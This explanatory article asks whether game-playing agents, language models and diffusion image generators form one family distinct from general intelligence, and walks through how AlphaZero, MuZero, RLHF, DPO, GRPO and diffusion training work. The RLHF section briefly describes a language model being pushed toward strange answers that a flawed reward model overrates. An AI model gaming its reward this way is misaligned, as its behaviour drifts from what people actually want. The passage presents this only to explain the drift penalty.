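# Are game-playing, language and diffusion AI systems one family, distinct from general intelligence?

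## What does it mean to say these systems form one family?

People often group game-playing agents, large language models and diffusion image generators together as "current AI" and contrast them with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could learn and do roughly any intellectual task a human can. People who do this are claiming both that the three kinds of system belong together and that general intelligence is a different kind of thing. Here, "one-family claim" means both claims together.

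In the debate over how soon AGI will come, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Do confident short timelines make sense?* groups "gippities and diffusers" (chatbots and image generators) as systems that do not form ideas for themselves the way children do. Thane Ruthenis argues in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023) that current systems and AGI are different classes of system, and that findings about current systems may well not carry over to AGI.

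### The three kinds of system

DeepMind's program AlphaZero is the usual example of a game-playing agent. It learned by reinforcement learning, that is, from rewards for its moves rather than from examples of correct moves. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero started from random play, given only the rules, and reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go within 24 hours.

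ChatGPT is a familiar example of a language model, a network that predicts text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. To write an answer, the model predicts a token, adds it to the text so far, and predicts the next one from the longer text. Models that produce output this way are called autoregressive.

Stable Diffusion makes a picture from a written description. During training, its developers added random noise to images, and the network learned to remove it. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until a picture remains.

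All three kinds of system contain a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its input is numbers that represent a board position, a text or a noisy image. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums through a simple fixed function to the next layer. The output is also numbers, such as a probability for every legal move or every possible next token. Deep learning means working with networks of many layers, and a large network has billions of weights.

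The weights begin as random numbers, so an untrained network produces rubbish. Training fixes this with the help of a loss, a single number that measures how wrong an output is. For a language model the usual loss on one token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. If *p* was 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. If it was 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. For every weight, the training program works out how the loss would change if that weight went up slightly, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

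new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

This is gradient descent, and developers repeat it over enormous numbers of examples. The three kinds of system differ in what the loss compares their output with. For AlphaZero, it is the results of its own games and searches. For a language model, it is mostly text that people wrote. For an image generator, it is either the clean images or the noise that developers mixed into them.

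Training and use are separate stages, and developers normally don't change the weights once training ends. When someone tells ChatGPT something during a chat, the network takes that message as part of its input for later replies, but its weights don't change. AlphaZero likewise plays a match with the weights it had when training ended.

Language models, and now many image generators, use a network design called the transformer. It splits its input into pieces, and at every layer each piece can draw information from the others, in proportions that the network computes for each input. In an autoregressive language model, a rule called a mask lets each token draw only on those before it. AlphaZero did not use a transformer. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero's network as 20 blocks of the ResNet, an older image-processing design, joined to a search through possible moves.

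General intelligence is harder to define than any of this. The working definition above requires a system to learn as well as do, so one that had every existing skill but could not learn a new one would not qualify. *unsolved research problems on the road to agi*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a similar definition, which requires thinking, planning and learning at a human level. Humans are an imperfect standard because they are good at what mattered to their survival and poor at much else. But they are the only agreed example of general intelligence, and both sides of the argument appeal to them.

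### Unity and distinctness

The one-family view combines two claims, and arguments for one do little to support the other. Unity is the claim that game-playing agents, language models and diffusion image generators belong to one kind. Distinctness is the claim that general intelligence differs in kind from all three, so that no amount of further development along the same lines would turn any of them into it. Anyone who thinks that even one of the three differs from general intelligence only in degree therefore rejects distinctness.

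| Unity | Distinctness | Who would hold this |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A critic who sees one technology, deep learning, and thinks it a dead end for general intelligence |
| Yes | No | An engineer who sees one technology that is becoming more general year by year |
| No | Yes | A psychologist who sees three unrelated tools, none of which works as a mind does |
| No | No | A forecaster who thinks language models are growing into general intelligence, and that game-players and image generators are another matter |

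Real people hold views close to several of these. Sublime (2024) takes the critic's position in *The AI Race*, treating current neural-network architectures as a group and judging them a poor basis for AGI. Nathan Lambert's view in *AGI Roundup* (2023) is close to the engineer's. He discusses the weaknesses of Go programs and chatbots together, as weaknesses of deep learning, and puts AGI "on a spectrum", so for him the question is how general a system is. Ruthenis takes the opposite view in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, holding that a system either is an AGI or is not, "with nothing in-between".

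The best-known critics of treating AI as one family are two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), they compare the term "AI" to a language whose only word for cars, bicycles and spacecraft is "vehicle", so that people argue about whether vehicles are good for the environment while one side means bicycles and the other means trucks. Kapoor told Princeton Engineering that among the things called AI "the underlying technologies often have nothing to do with each other." He was mainly objecting to the confusion of chatbots with software that predicts, say, who will repay a loan. The book itself groups chatbots and image generators together as generative AI. The vehicle analogy is therefore a reason to distrust the umbrella term, but it leaves open whether game-playing, language and diffusion systems belong under a narrower one.

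### Three ways of sorting

Whether game-playing, language and diffusion systems form one family depends on how one classifies them. People in this dispute classify them in at least three ways and don't always say which they are using.

One way to group systems is by how they are built, which includes the network's design, what the loss measures and how the system produces its output. Whether game-playing, language and diffusion systems form one family then depends on the level of detail. All three are neural networks trained by gradient descent, so they belong together under that broad description. A more detailed description separates them, because AlphaZero has a search procedure that the other two lack, and ChatGPT writes from left to right while Stable Diffusion works on the whole picture at once.

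Another way to define a family is by descent. Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) arranges the history of AI as an evolutionary tree, with neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017 and chatbots in 2022. Two systems are more closely related if their last common ancestor is more recent. Today's chatbots are close relatives, while AlphaZero, which has no transformer, would branch off at deep learning.

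Alexander uses the tree to ask where AGI would sit. By his account, Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, thinks the first AGIs may come from deep learning, though not from language models. If LeCun is right, and if the three systems form a family because they descend from deep learning, then AGI would belong to it too. A definition of the family broad enough to include AlphaZero may therefore also include general intelligence. Gary Marcus, another critic, expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else, which would put it partly inside the family.

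AI systems can also be sorted by what they can do, as policy documents tend to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote for governments, covers "general-purpose AI", meaning systems that can perform a variety of tasks. It lists types including language systems, image generators, robots and AI agents, but gives no game-playing programs as examples. AlphaZero would not fit the definition because, although its method worked for three games, each game needed its own trained network, and *Learning to Play* notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. Calling AlphaZero "general" or "narrow" is therefore ambiguous unless one specifies whether the word refers to the training method, which was fairly general, or to the narrow networks it produced.

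These ways of sorting can put the same system in different groups. DiffusionGemma, which Google released in June 2026, is a diffusion language model, meaning that it writes text by removing noise. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), it starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises them all together, over about a dozen passes on average, until they form readable text. Google's *DiffusionGemma* announcement compares this to image generators that start from visual static. DiffusionGemma therefore belongs with Stable Diffusion when systems are sorted by how they produce their output.

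Its descent puts it with the language models instead. The team started from the finished weights of Gemma 4, an ordinary autoregressive language model, kept the same transformer, and retrained it with less than a tenth of the training text that Gemma 4 had needed. On Alexander's tree, it descends directly from Gemma 4 and is only distantly related to Stable Diffusion. Its abilities are also those of a chatbot. It answers questions, writes code and reasons step by step before answering, faster than Gemma 4 but somewhat less well. The company Inception sells a model of this type, Mercury 3, for customer support and tutoring, and Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* compares it with chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic but with no image generators.

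Even the way DiffusionGemma is built doesn't place it in a single category, because its weights can run as either a diffusion model or a left-to-right language model. When the team loaded them back into the original Gemma 4 set-up, the model wrote from left to right again, and scored between Gemma 4 and its own diffusion mode. The last stage of its training also relied on rewards, the method used to train game-playing agents.

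These systems may still form one family, but the claim that "they are all the same kind of thing" is incomplete until the speaker says which classification they are using.

### Which shared properties matter

Any three things have something in common. AlphaZero, ChatGPT and Stable Diffusion all run on computer chips and use a lot of electricity, and nobody would conclude from this that general intelligence is a different kind of thing. To get from "these systems share a property" to distinctness, the property has to pass a test. It counts only if:

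1. all three kinds of system have it;
2. a general intelligence would lack it;
3. nobody can remove it without changing the design.

An inability counts as a property too, and most of the serious candidates are inabilities.

Dependence on human-made data, a common charge against current AI, fails this test. It fits ChatGPT and Stable Diffusion but not AlphaZero, which had no human games to learn from. All three systems are trained by gradient descent, and removing it would certainly change their design, but it is far from clear that a general intelligence would do without it. Alexander expects AGI to use deep learning, reasoning that the human brain is itself a neural network.

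Some properties that looked essential to these systems only reflected what people had built at the time. In 2022, each kind of system produced one sort of output. AlphaZero produced moves, ChatGPT produced text, and Stable Diffusion produced pictures. A general intelligence would not have that restriction, so it might have seemed a reasonable basis then for calling these systems distinct from one. Developers have since removed the restriction without a new design, by training single networks on text and images together. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the image generators in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, also writes text.

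The Effective Altruism Forum post *unsolved research problems on the road to agi* offers more promising candidates. It lists hierarchical planning (breaking a goal into smaller goals), continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability as problems that language models have not solved. To use any of these to support the one-family claim, someone must show that AlphaZero and Stable Diffusion also have the problem, and for the same reason. Planning is already doubtful, because AlphaZero's search is designed to look many moves ahead.

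The phrase "without changing the design" is the hardest part of the test to apply. A different network structure, loss, or rule about when the weights may change makes a new design, but more data, a bigger network or a longer training run does not. By that standard, the step from Gemma 4 to DiffusionGemma changed the design, because the loss and the mask both changed, yet it took few resources by the standards of the field. A property can therefore pass the test, and mark a true difference in kind, even if a modest amount of engineering could remove it.

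For this reason, how different general intelligence is from current systems is a separate question from how long it will take to build. Alexander illustrates this by assuming that the wait for the next big advance will be about as long as the time since the last one. On that assumption, even people who think AGI needs a shift as large as the transformer, or as deep learning itself, should give a 25 per cent chance that the shift arrives within three to five years. The assumption is crude and the figures are only as reliable as it is, but the two questions are separate even if the figures are wrong.

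## How does a game-playing agent learn?

Reinforcement learning describes every task in the same few terms. A state is the situation an agent faces, such as a chess position with White to move. An action is something the agent can do there, such as a legal move. A reward is a number the agent receives after an action. In chess, the reward is 0 until the game ends, then +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which usually gives each one a probability. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from then on, so the agent nearly always wins from a chess position with a value close to 1.

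In long tasks, designers often make later rewards count for less. They choose a discount γ (gamma) just below 1 and add up the rewards as

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward that comes 100 steps later is worth about 0.37 of the same reward now.

Rewards give a game-playing agent little information. A chess game of 80 moves ends in a single number that doesn't identify the good moves. Much of the agent's design is meant to turn that number into guidance for each move.

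*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) describes the agent that made this approach famous, a deep Q-network (DQN) that played Atari video games. It received four small screen images and the game score. For each possible action, its network estimated an action-value, the discounted reward to expect after taking that action and playing as well as possible from then on. Training moved each estimate towards the reward that actually followed plus the discount factor γ times the best action-value in the next state, so information about a reward spread back to the actions that had led to it. To keep training stable, the team trained the network on random samples of stored experience and used an older copy of the network to calculate the targets for its estimates. With the same settings for 49 games, DQN reached more than 75 per cent of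 a professional tester's score on 29 of them. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) describes how it learned in Breakout to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall so that the ball would knock out bricks from behind. But DQN did badly at games that need long plans, such as Montezuma's Revenge, and it had no way of trying out a sequence of moves before making one.

### AlphaZero's network and search

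*Learning to Play* recounts that chess programs since the 1950s have combined a search ahead through possible moves with a function that scores the positions it finds. People designed the scoring function by hand for Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. AlphaZero also searches ahead, but it uses a neural network to score positions.

The network takes in a position and outputs *p*, a probability for every possible move, and *v*, a number between −1 and +1 that predicts the result of the game. The search uses *p* to choose which moves to examine and *v* to judge a position without playing to the end.

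The method of search is Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations. Each addition to the tree, or simulation, has three steps:

1. Start from the current position and keep following the move with the highest score, for both sides, until this leads to a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. Run the network on that position to get *p* and *v*.
3. Go back along the path, add 1 to the visit count of every move on it, and include *v* in each move's average result, with the sign reversed where the opponent was to move.

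During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for every move it played. The score in step 1 is

score = Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through the move. P is the probability the network gave the move, n is the number of visits the search has made to it, and N is the total number of visits to all the moves from that position. The constant c sets how much the search explores. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) gives a version in which c starts at 1.25 and rises slowly, to about 1.29 after 800 visits.

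Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, with 15 visits in total, and c is 1.5. The square root of 15 is about 3.87.

| Move | Average result Q | Probability P | Visits n | Exploration term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 10 | 1.5 × 0.5 × 3.87 / 11 = 0.26 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 4 | 1.5 × 0.3 × 3.87 / 5 = 0.35 | **0.65** |
| C | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.5 × 0.2 × 3.87 / 2 = 0.58 | 0.58 |

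The next simulation goes to B. The network had favoured A, but B's results have been better, and A has already had most of the visits. C is close behind despite its poor average, because a single visit is weak evidence. If B's average is still 0.3 after its next visit, B and C will tie at 0.60, so a result that lowers B's average even slightly would send the following simulation to C.

Older chess programs assume that each side will play its best move, and pass one score from the end of the best line back to the start instead of averaging over many positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* gives a reason for averaging when a neural network does the scoring. The network sometimes makes large errors, and a search for the single best line tends to carry the largest of them back to the start, while averaging partly cancels them out.

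After the simulations, the program divides each move's visits by the total. These proportions form π, the search's policy. In a match, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits. To vary its games in training, it usually picks a move at random in proportion to π, and it also adds noise to the network's probabilities for the current position.

### Training on the search's own output

In self-play, AlphaZero plays both sides. It stores every position along with π, the visit proportions from the search there, and *z*, the final result for the player to move. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to reduce this loss:

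loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + a penalty on large weights

The term (z − v)² measures how far the predicted result was from the real one. If *v* was 0.2 and the player lost, the term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. Across many games, predicting the average result makes this term smallest, so *v* settles at 0.2 for positions that players win 60 per cent of the time and lose 40 per cent.

The term −π · log *p* compares the network's move probabilities, *p*, with π, the share of the search's visits that each move received. The program multiplies each move's π by its −log *p* and adds up the products. This is the language model's loss from the previous section, except that the target is a set of proportions over several moves instead of one correct token. Suppose 800 simulations from the position in the table end with 200 visits to A, 560 to B and 40 to C. Then π is 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. The network's *p*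 was 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the term is about 1.10. The term reaches its minimum, about 0.75, when *p* matches π exactly, so training raises the network's probability for B.

The penalty is a small constant times the sum of the squares of all the weights. It discourages extreme weights, which tend to fit chance patterns in the training games.

The move probabilities *p* learn from the search's visit counts and not directly from reward, since the result *z* does not appear in the term for *p*. If AlphaZero played B and lost, training on that position would still make B more likely next time, because the search gave it the most visits. A simpler kind of reinforcement learning would make every move of a lost game less likely, including the good ones. Reward still affects *p* through the search, because the results of games train *v*, the *v* of many positions makes up Q, Q steers the visits, and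 the visits train *p*.

This works because a search guided by the network plays better than the network alone. The network learns to predict what the search will choose, which improves the next search and so gives the network a better target. Training can start from random weights because the rules determine the true result whenever a simulation reaches the end of a game, so some early feedback is correct even when every *v* is meaningless.

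Schrittwieser and colleagues tested how much search contributes to learning by training MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. When they removed the search and replaced MuZero's loss with one like DQN's, the agent learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. In a separate comparison, MuZero learned an effective policy with only six simulations per move, fewer than the eight possible actions, and much better policies with more simulations. These results come from one game, but they fit the idea that search gives a network more precise guidance than rewards alone.

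### AlphaZero's scale and results

DeepMind trained AlphaZero on each game for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* reports that 5,000 of Google's TPU chips generated the self-play games while 16 newer ones trained the network. Chess took 44 million games of self-play and shogi 24 million, according to the earlier *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. The trained programs then played matches in which each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds a move.

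| Game | Training time | Opponent | AlphaZero's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion | 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses |
| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo, the 2017 computer champion | Won 91.2 per cent of games |
| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's earlier self-taught program | Won 61 per cent of games |

AlphaZero took 30 hours of training to overtake the program that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol, longer than in the 2017 version of the work.

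AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, yet AlphaZero won a match with a tenth of Stockfish's time. It was much better at selecting which positions to examine. But it did more than a thousandth of Stockfish's computing per second, because running a large neural network on one position takes far more arithmetic than Stockfish's scoring did. AlphaZero also had four TPUs, which Stockfish could not have used.

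AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game, partly because the input and output formats differed. The chess network took in 119 grids of 8 × 8 numbers and gave probabilities for 4,672 possible moves. The shogi network took in 362 grids of 9 × 9 and covered 11,259 moves, while the Go network took in 17 grids of 19 × 19 and covered 362 moves. Weights for one format don't fit another. A common format would not have been enough by itself, because training on chess doesn't adjust the weights for Go.

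The program used the same settings for all three games, apart from the amount of exploration noise and the schedule for step sizes. In *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) called it an important step towards flexible systems, but wrote that AI systems that master one skill still often fail when the task changes slightly.

### MuZero learns its own model of the rules

AlphaZero's search depended on rules that DeepMind had programmed to determine which moves were legal, what position each move led to and when a game was over. Many tasks outside board games, such as controlling a robot, have no exact rules to program. MuZero uses a learned model instead of programmed rules.

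The model has three parts. The first turns what the agent observes, such as a Go board or recent Atari screens, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third gives *p* and *v* for any hidden state, as AlphaZero's network did for positions. The search works much as before, except that it moves between hidden states and never uses the rules to work out what an imagined move would do.

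To train the model, MuZero starts from a point in a game it has played and runs the model forward through the next five actions it took. At each step, the loss compares the predicted reward with the real one, *v* with the result that followed, and *p* with the search's visit proportions. The loss doesn't require a hidden state to look like the board or to contain enough information to redraw it. MuZero's world model, the internal representation it uses to predict what happens next, can therefore leave out anything that doesn't help to predict rewards, results and good moves.

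Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go, with a somewhat smaller network. On 57 Atari games, its median score was about 20 times a human tester's, counting random play as zero, and MuZero beat the best previous agent on 42 of them. It was the first method to lead both in board games, where agents that plan had done best, and in video games, where agents without a model had done best.

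The learned model was more reliable in some games than in others. In Go, MuZero had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second, yet its play kept improving when it had ten seconds, and it did as well as AlphaZero, which used the exact rules. In Atari, longer searches helped only a little and stopped helping beyond about 100 simulations, perhaps because the model was less accurate for Atari games. MuZero still needed the real game to learn from and a list of the legal moves in the current position. Its model predicted a single outcome for each action, and the method did not directly cover games with hidden information, such as poker.

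### What changes during play

Although the weights stay fixed during a match, AlphaZero searches from whatever position comes up, including positions that never occurred in training, and more search time usually gives a better move. In this sense, AlphaZero works things out as it plays. But the program discards the search tree when the game ends and doesn't use the results to update the weights.

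When DeepMind tested AlphaZero against a version of Stockfish that played its openings from a fixed book, the team added some randomness to AlphaZero's opening moves to avoid repeating games. AlphaZero lost more games as a result. It would need more training to prepare for an opening it had lost to, whereas a human player could study the opening after the game.

### Learning rules that machines discovered

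People designed DQN's targets and AlphaZero's loss. Researchers at Google DeepMind (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) automated this design work. Their learning rule, DiscoRL, is a neural network that takes an agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input and outputs targets for training the agent's own network.

DiscoRL also starts with random weights, so at first the agents trained with it learn nothing useful. The team used it to train a large number of agents, each on its own game, and calculated how a small change to the rule's weights would have affected the rewards the agents later earned. They then adjusted the weights in the direction that raised those rewards. Gradient descent therefore trained both the agents and the rule.

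The agents also made some predictions that the team had given no meaning, and the rule could use them in any way. Some of these predictions turned out to carry information about upcoming large rewards and how uncertain the agent's policy would be.

Oh and colleagues discovered one version of the rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games, and another, Disco103, using those and 46 others. They then used them to train new agents on games not used in the discovery, including Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, and found that the rules matched or beat the best existing methods on a number of benchmarks. The rule also improved as they added more games, and more varied ones. An earlier rule, in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020), came from simple tasks such as moving around a grid.

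People still chose the games, designed the networks and decided to use gradient descent. An agent trained with Disco103 also has to learn each new game from scratch, as AlphaZero did.

A discovered learning rule can be a program rather than a neural network. In *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and revise programs, to find new learning algorithms for games with hidden information. Some outperformed the best human-designed algorithms. A language model can therefore help build a game-playing agent, though the two are still separate systems.

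*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up study, treats it as an open question whether Disco103 still works well beside a teammate that is also learning, since Disco103 came from games with a single learner. In another follow-up, *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) tried to do without human-designed games. He used random neural networks to determine what each action did and what reward it earned, picked sixteen learnable games from the results, and trained a rule on them using DiscoRL's method.

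Agents trained with the new rule scored higher than agents trained with its untrained starting version on all 26 games that Gaspard tried, including six that people had designed. In LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, the average score rose from −185 to 47. DQN, by then more than a decade old, scored 188, and it beat the new rule on all six human-designed games and all sixteen training games. Gaspard made only one discovery run, with far less computing power than DeepMind had used for Disco103, so it is too early to tell whether random games could produce a rule as good as the ones people have written.

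## How do language models and diffusion image generators learn?

AlphaZero produced its own training data by playing, while language models and diffusion image generators start from data that people made, mainly text and captioned pictures from the web. The training program hides part of this data, and the network learns to restore it. A language model predicts the next token of a text, and an image generator estimates which part of a noisy picture is noise. The program can always check the network's answer against the original token or the noise it added.

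By 2026, some of this data comes from other AI systems. For one image generator, NVIDIA collected about 326 million captioned pictures from the web and added about 48 million that another AI system had generated, according to *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026). NVIDIA also used AI models to describe the pictures, and removed those whose captions didn't match.

### Tokens and attention

Before a language model processes a text, a separate program splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand entries. The program keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into several tokens. The network stores a list of numbers, called a vector, for every token in the vocabulary. Training adjusts these numbers along with the network's other weights.

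A token starts with the same vector in every text, whatever the words around it mean. Attention is the step that brings in the context. At each layer, the network computes three new vectors from each token's current one: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it multiplies the token's query by another token's key, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score. It does this for every token that the first one may draw on. A function called softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The token receives a mixture of the other tokens' values in those shares. *UniDG* (2026) uses the standard formula, there in an image generator:

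attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the number of entries in each key. Dividing the scores by √d keeps them from growing with d.

Suppose a model is processing "Anna filled the kettle and switched it on", and has reached "it". Its scores are 3 for "kettle", 1 for "Anna" and 0 for "filled", and the other words' scores are too low to matter. Raising e to each score gives 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the shares are about 84, 11 and 4 per cent, and "it" takes most of its new information from "kettle". The queries and keys come from weights that training adjusts to improve the predictions, so nobody programs the model to connect these two words.

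Each layer runs attention several times in parallel with different weights, then passes each token's vector through a small, ordinary neural network. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

### Learning to predict the next token

Pretraining, the first and largest stage, uses the loss introduced earlier, −log *p* for the correct next token. Suppose the training text is "The cat sat", with one token per word and a special marker in front from which the model predicts "The".

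| Text so far | Correct next token | Probability *p* | Loss −log *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | The | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| The | cat | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| The cat | sat | 0.20 | 1.61 |

The average loss is 2.30 and the total is 6.91. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.001, the probability that the model would produce the whole text, and −log 0.001 is also 6.91. Lowering the loss therefore makes the training texts more probable.

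Gradient descent uses the slope of the loss with respect to each token's score. The slope is *p* − 1 for the correct token and *p* for any other token, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. After "The", the model gave the correct token, "cat", a probability of 0.1, so its slope is −0.9. If the model had given "dog" a probability of 0.3, the slope for "dog" would be 0.3. A training step moves each score against its slope, so it raises the score of "cat", lowers that of "dog", and barely changes the scores of other words with low probabilities.

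Other texts contain "The dog", and training on those raises the probability of "dog" after "The". These opposing effects balance when the model's probabilities match how often each word follows in the data, just as AlphaZero's *v* settles at the average result of a position. The loss never reaches zero, because nobody could predict every word of a text they hadn't read.

The mask stops each token from using information from later ones, so the training program can use every position in a text at once. One run of the network over 1,000 tokens gives about 1,000 predictions, each of which can be compared with the actual next token. AlphaZero, by contrast, had to run a search to get a target for each move.

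Predicting text well requires knowledge and skills as well as grammar. To predict the word after "The capital of Australia is", a model needs a fact, and to predict the last line of a worked sum, it helps to be able to add. Pretraining therefore gives a model a wide range of knowledge and skills without anyone choosing them one by one. But it also trains the model to continue any text as a web page might, so it may sometimes follow a question with another question, as in an exam paper.

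Developers usually deal with this by training the model further on written examples of good replies. The loss is the same, but it is normally computed only on the tokens of the reply. This supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to answer in the expected form. The model is still learning by imitation, so someone has to have written good replies first.

### Learning from people's preferences

Choosing the better of two answers is often easier than writing the ideal one, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes use of this. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and its main alternatives.

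The developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people to choose between them. They then train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r*. Its loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. If the chosen answer has a score of 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5, the reward model has given a 73 per cent probability to the choice the person really made, and the loss is 0.31. If the person had chosen the other answer, the loss would be 1.31. Only the difference between scores matters, so a score means nothing by itself.

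The language model then writes answers of its own, and reinforcement learning adjusts its weights to increase

r(answer) − β · log( π(answer) / π_ref(answer) )

Here π is the probability the model currently assigns to the answer, and π_ref is the probability it assigned at the start of this stage, computed from a frozen copy of the model. The second term penalizes drift from that earlier model, and β sets the size of the penalty.

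The penalty is needed because the reward model has learned from a limited number of comparisons. It can give a high score to a strange answer that no person would like, and training tends to push the language model toward such answers. Suppose β is 0.1. An answer with a score of 2.0 has become 20 times as likely as it was, so the penalty is 0.1 × log 20, or 0.30, and the total is 1.70. Another answer scores 2.5 but has become 100,000 times as likely, so its penalty is 1.15 and its total is only 1.35. Factors of that size are easy to reach because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens.

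Ideally, this training would produce the old model with the probability of each answer multiplied by e^(r/β), and the probabilities then rescaled to add up to 1. With β at 0.1, a half-point advantage in score multiplies an answer's probability relative to its rival's by about 150. Preference training can therefore change a model's behaviour a great deal, by changing which of its possible answers it usually gives. It mostly teaches manner and judgment, such as how long an answer should be, what tone suits it and when to refuse.

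The same result makes it possible to do without the reward model. If an ideal model's probabilities depend on the scores, then its probabilities also reveal the scores, apart from a constant that cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this to train the language model on the pairs themselves:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π/π_ref) for the chosen answer − log(π/π_ref) for the rejected one ] )

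This raises the probability of the chosen answer compared with the rejected one, and the frozen copy again limits how far the model moves.

### Learning from answers that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can check the result, so training doesn't need a network to predict what people would prefer. The program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run code on a set of tests. The reward, called a verifiable reward, might be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

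Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common way to train on them. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and each answer gets a weight, called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of the eight answers in a group are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes every token in the correct answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages. Correct answers have a larger advantage when they are rarer. If seven of the eight were correct, each would have an advantage of only 0.38, while the one wrong answer would have −2.65.

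If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

The update for each token is

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

A is the answer's advantage, and ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The clip function keeps ρ within a narrow range set by ε. With ε at 0.2, once a token in a good answer has become 1.2 times as likely, making it even more likely doesn't increase the objective until the model has written fresh answers. GRPO averages this over all the tokens and answers, and can also subtract a drift penalty like the one in RLHF.

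GRPO uses a simpler kind of reinforcement learning than AlphaZero, with no search to judge individual steps. Each answer gets a single score that applies to all its steps, so when a solution ends correctly despite a wrong step, training makes that step more likely too. The method still works because good steps appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones, and the errors partly cancel out over many problems.

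It also works because pretraining has already made the model able to succeed sometimes. AlphaZero could start from random weights, but a language model that did so would write meaningless strings of tokens, and every answer would get 0, so the model would not learn.

Verifiable rewards add a standard that doesn't come from human examples. *Notes from an ICML 2025 Tutorial* (Eysenbach and Zhang, 2025) explains the difference using Tetris. A program that learns to copy recorded players will only be as good as those players, while one that learns from the score gets its training data from its own play and doesn't have that limit. Similarly, a developer can reward a correct proof without knowing how to find one. Researchers disagree about how much this training creates new abilities and how much it makes a model use existing ones more reliably.

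### Learning to remove noise

A computer stores a picture as numbers for the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. Suppose these run from −1 to 1. To make a training example for a diffusion model, the program takes a clean picture, picks a noise level at random and changes every number according to this formula, which Ma and colleagues give in their survey:

x_t = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · ε

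Here x₀ is the clean value, x_t is the noisy one, and ε is random noise from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The number *a* sets the noise level. The picture is almost clean when *a* is near 1 and almost pure noise when *a* is near 0. The square roots keep the spread of the numbers roughly the same at every noise level, because the picture's variance (the square of its standard deviation) is multiplied by *a* and the noise adds 1 − *a*.

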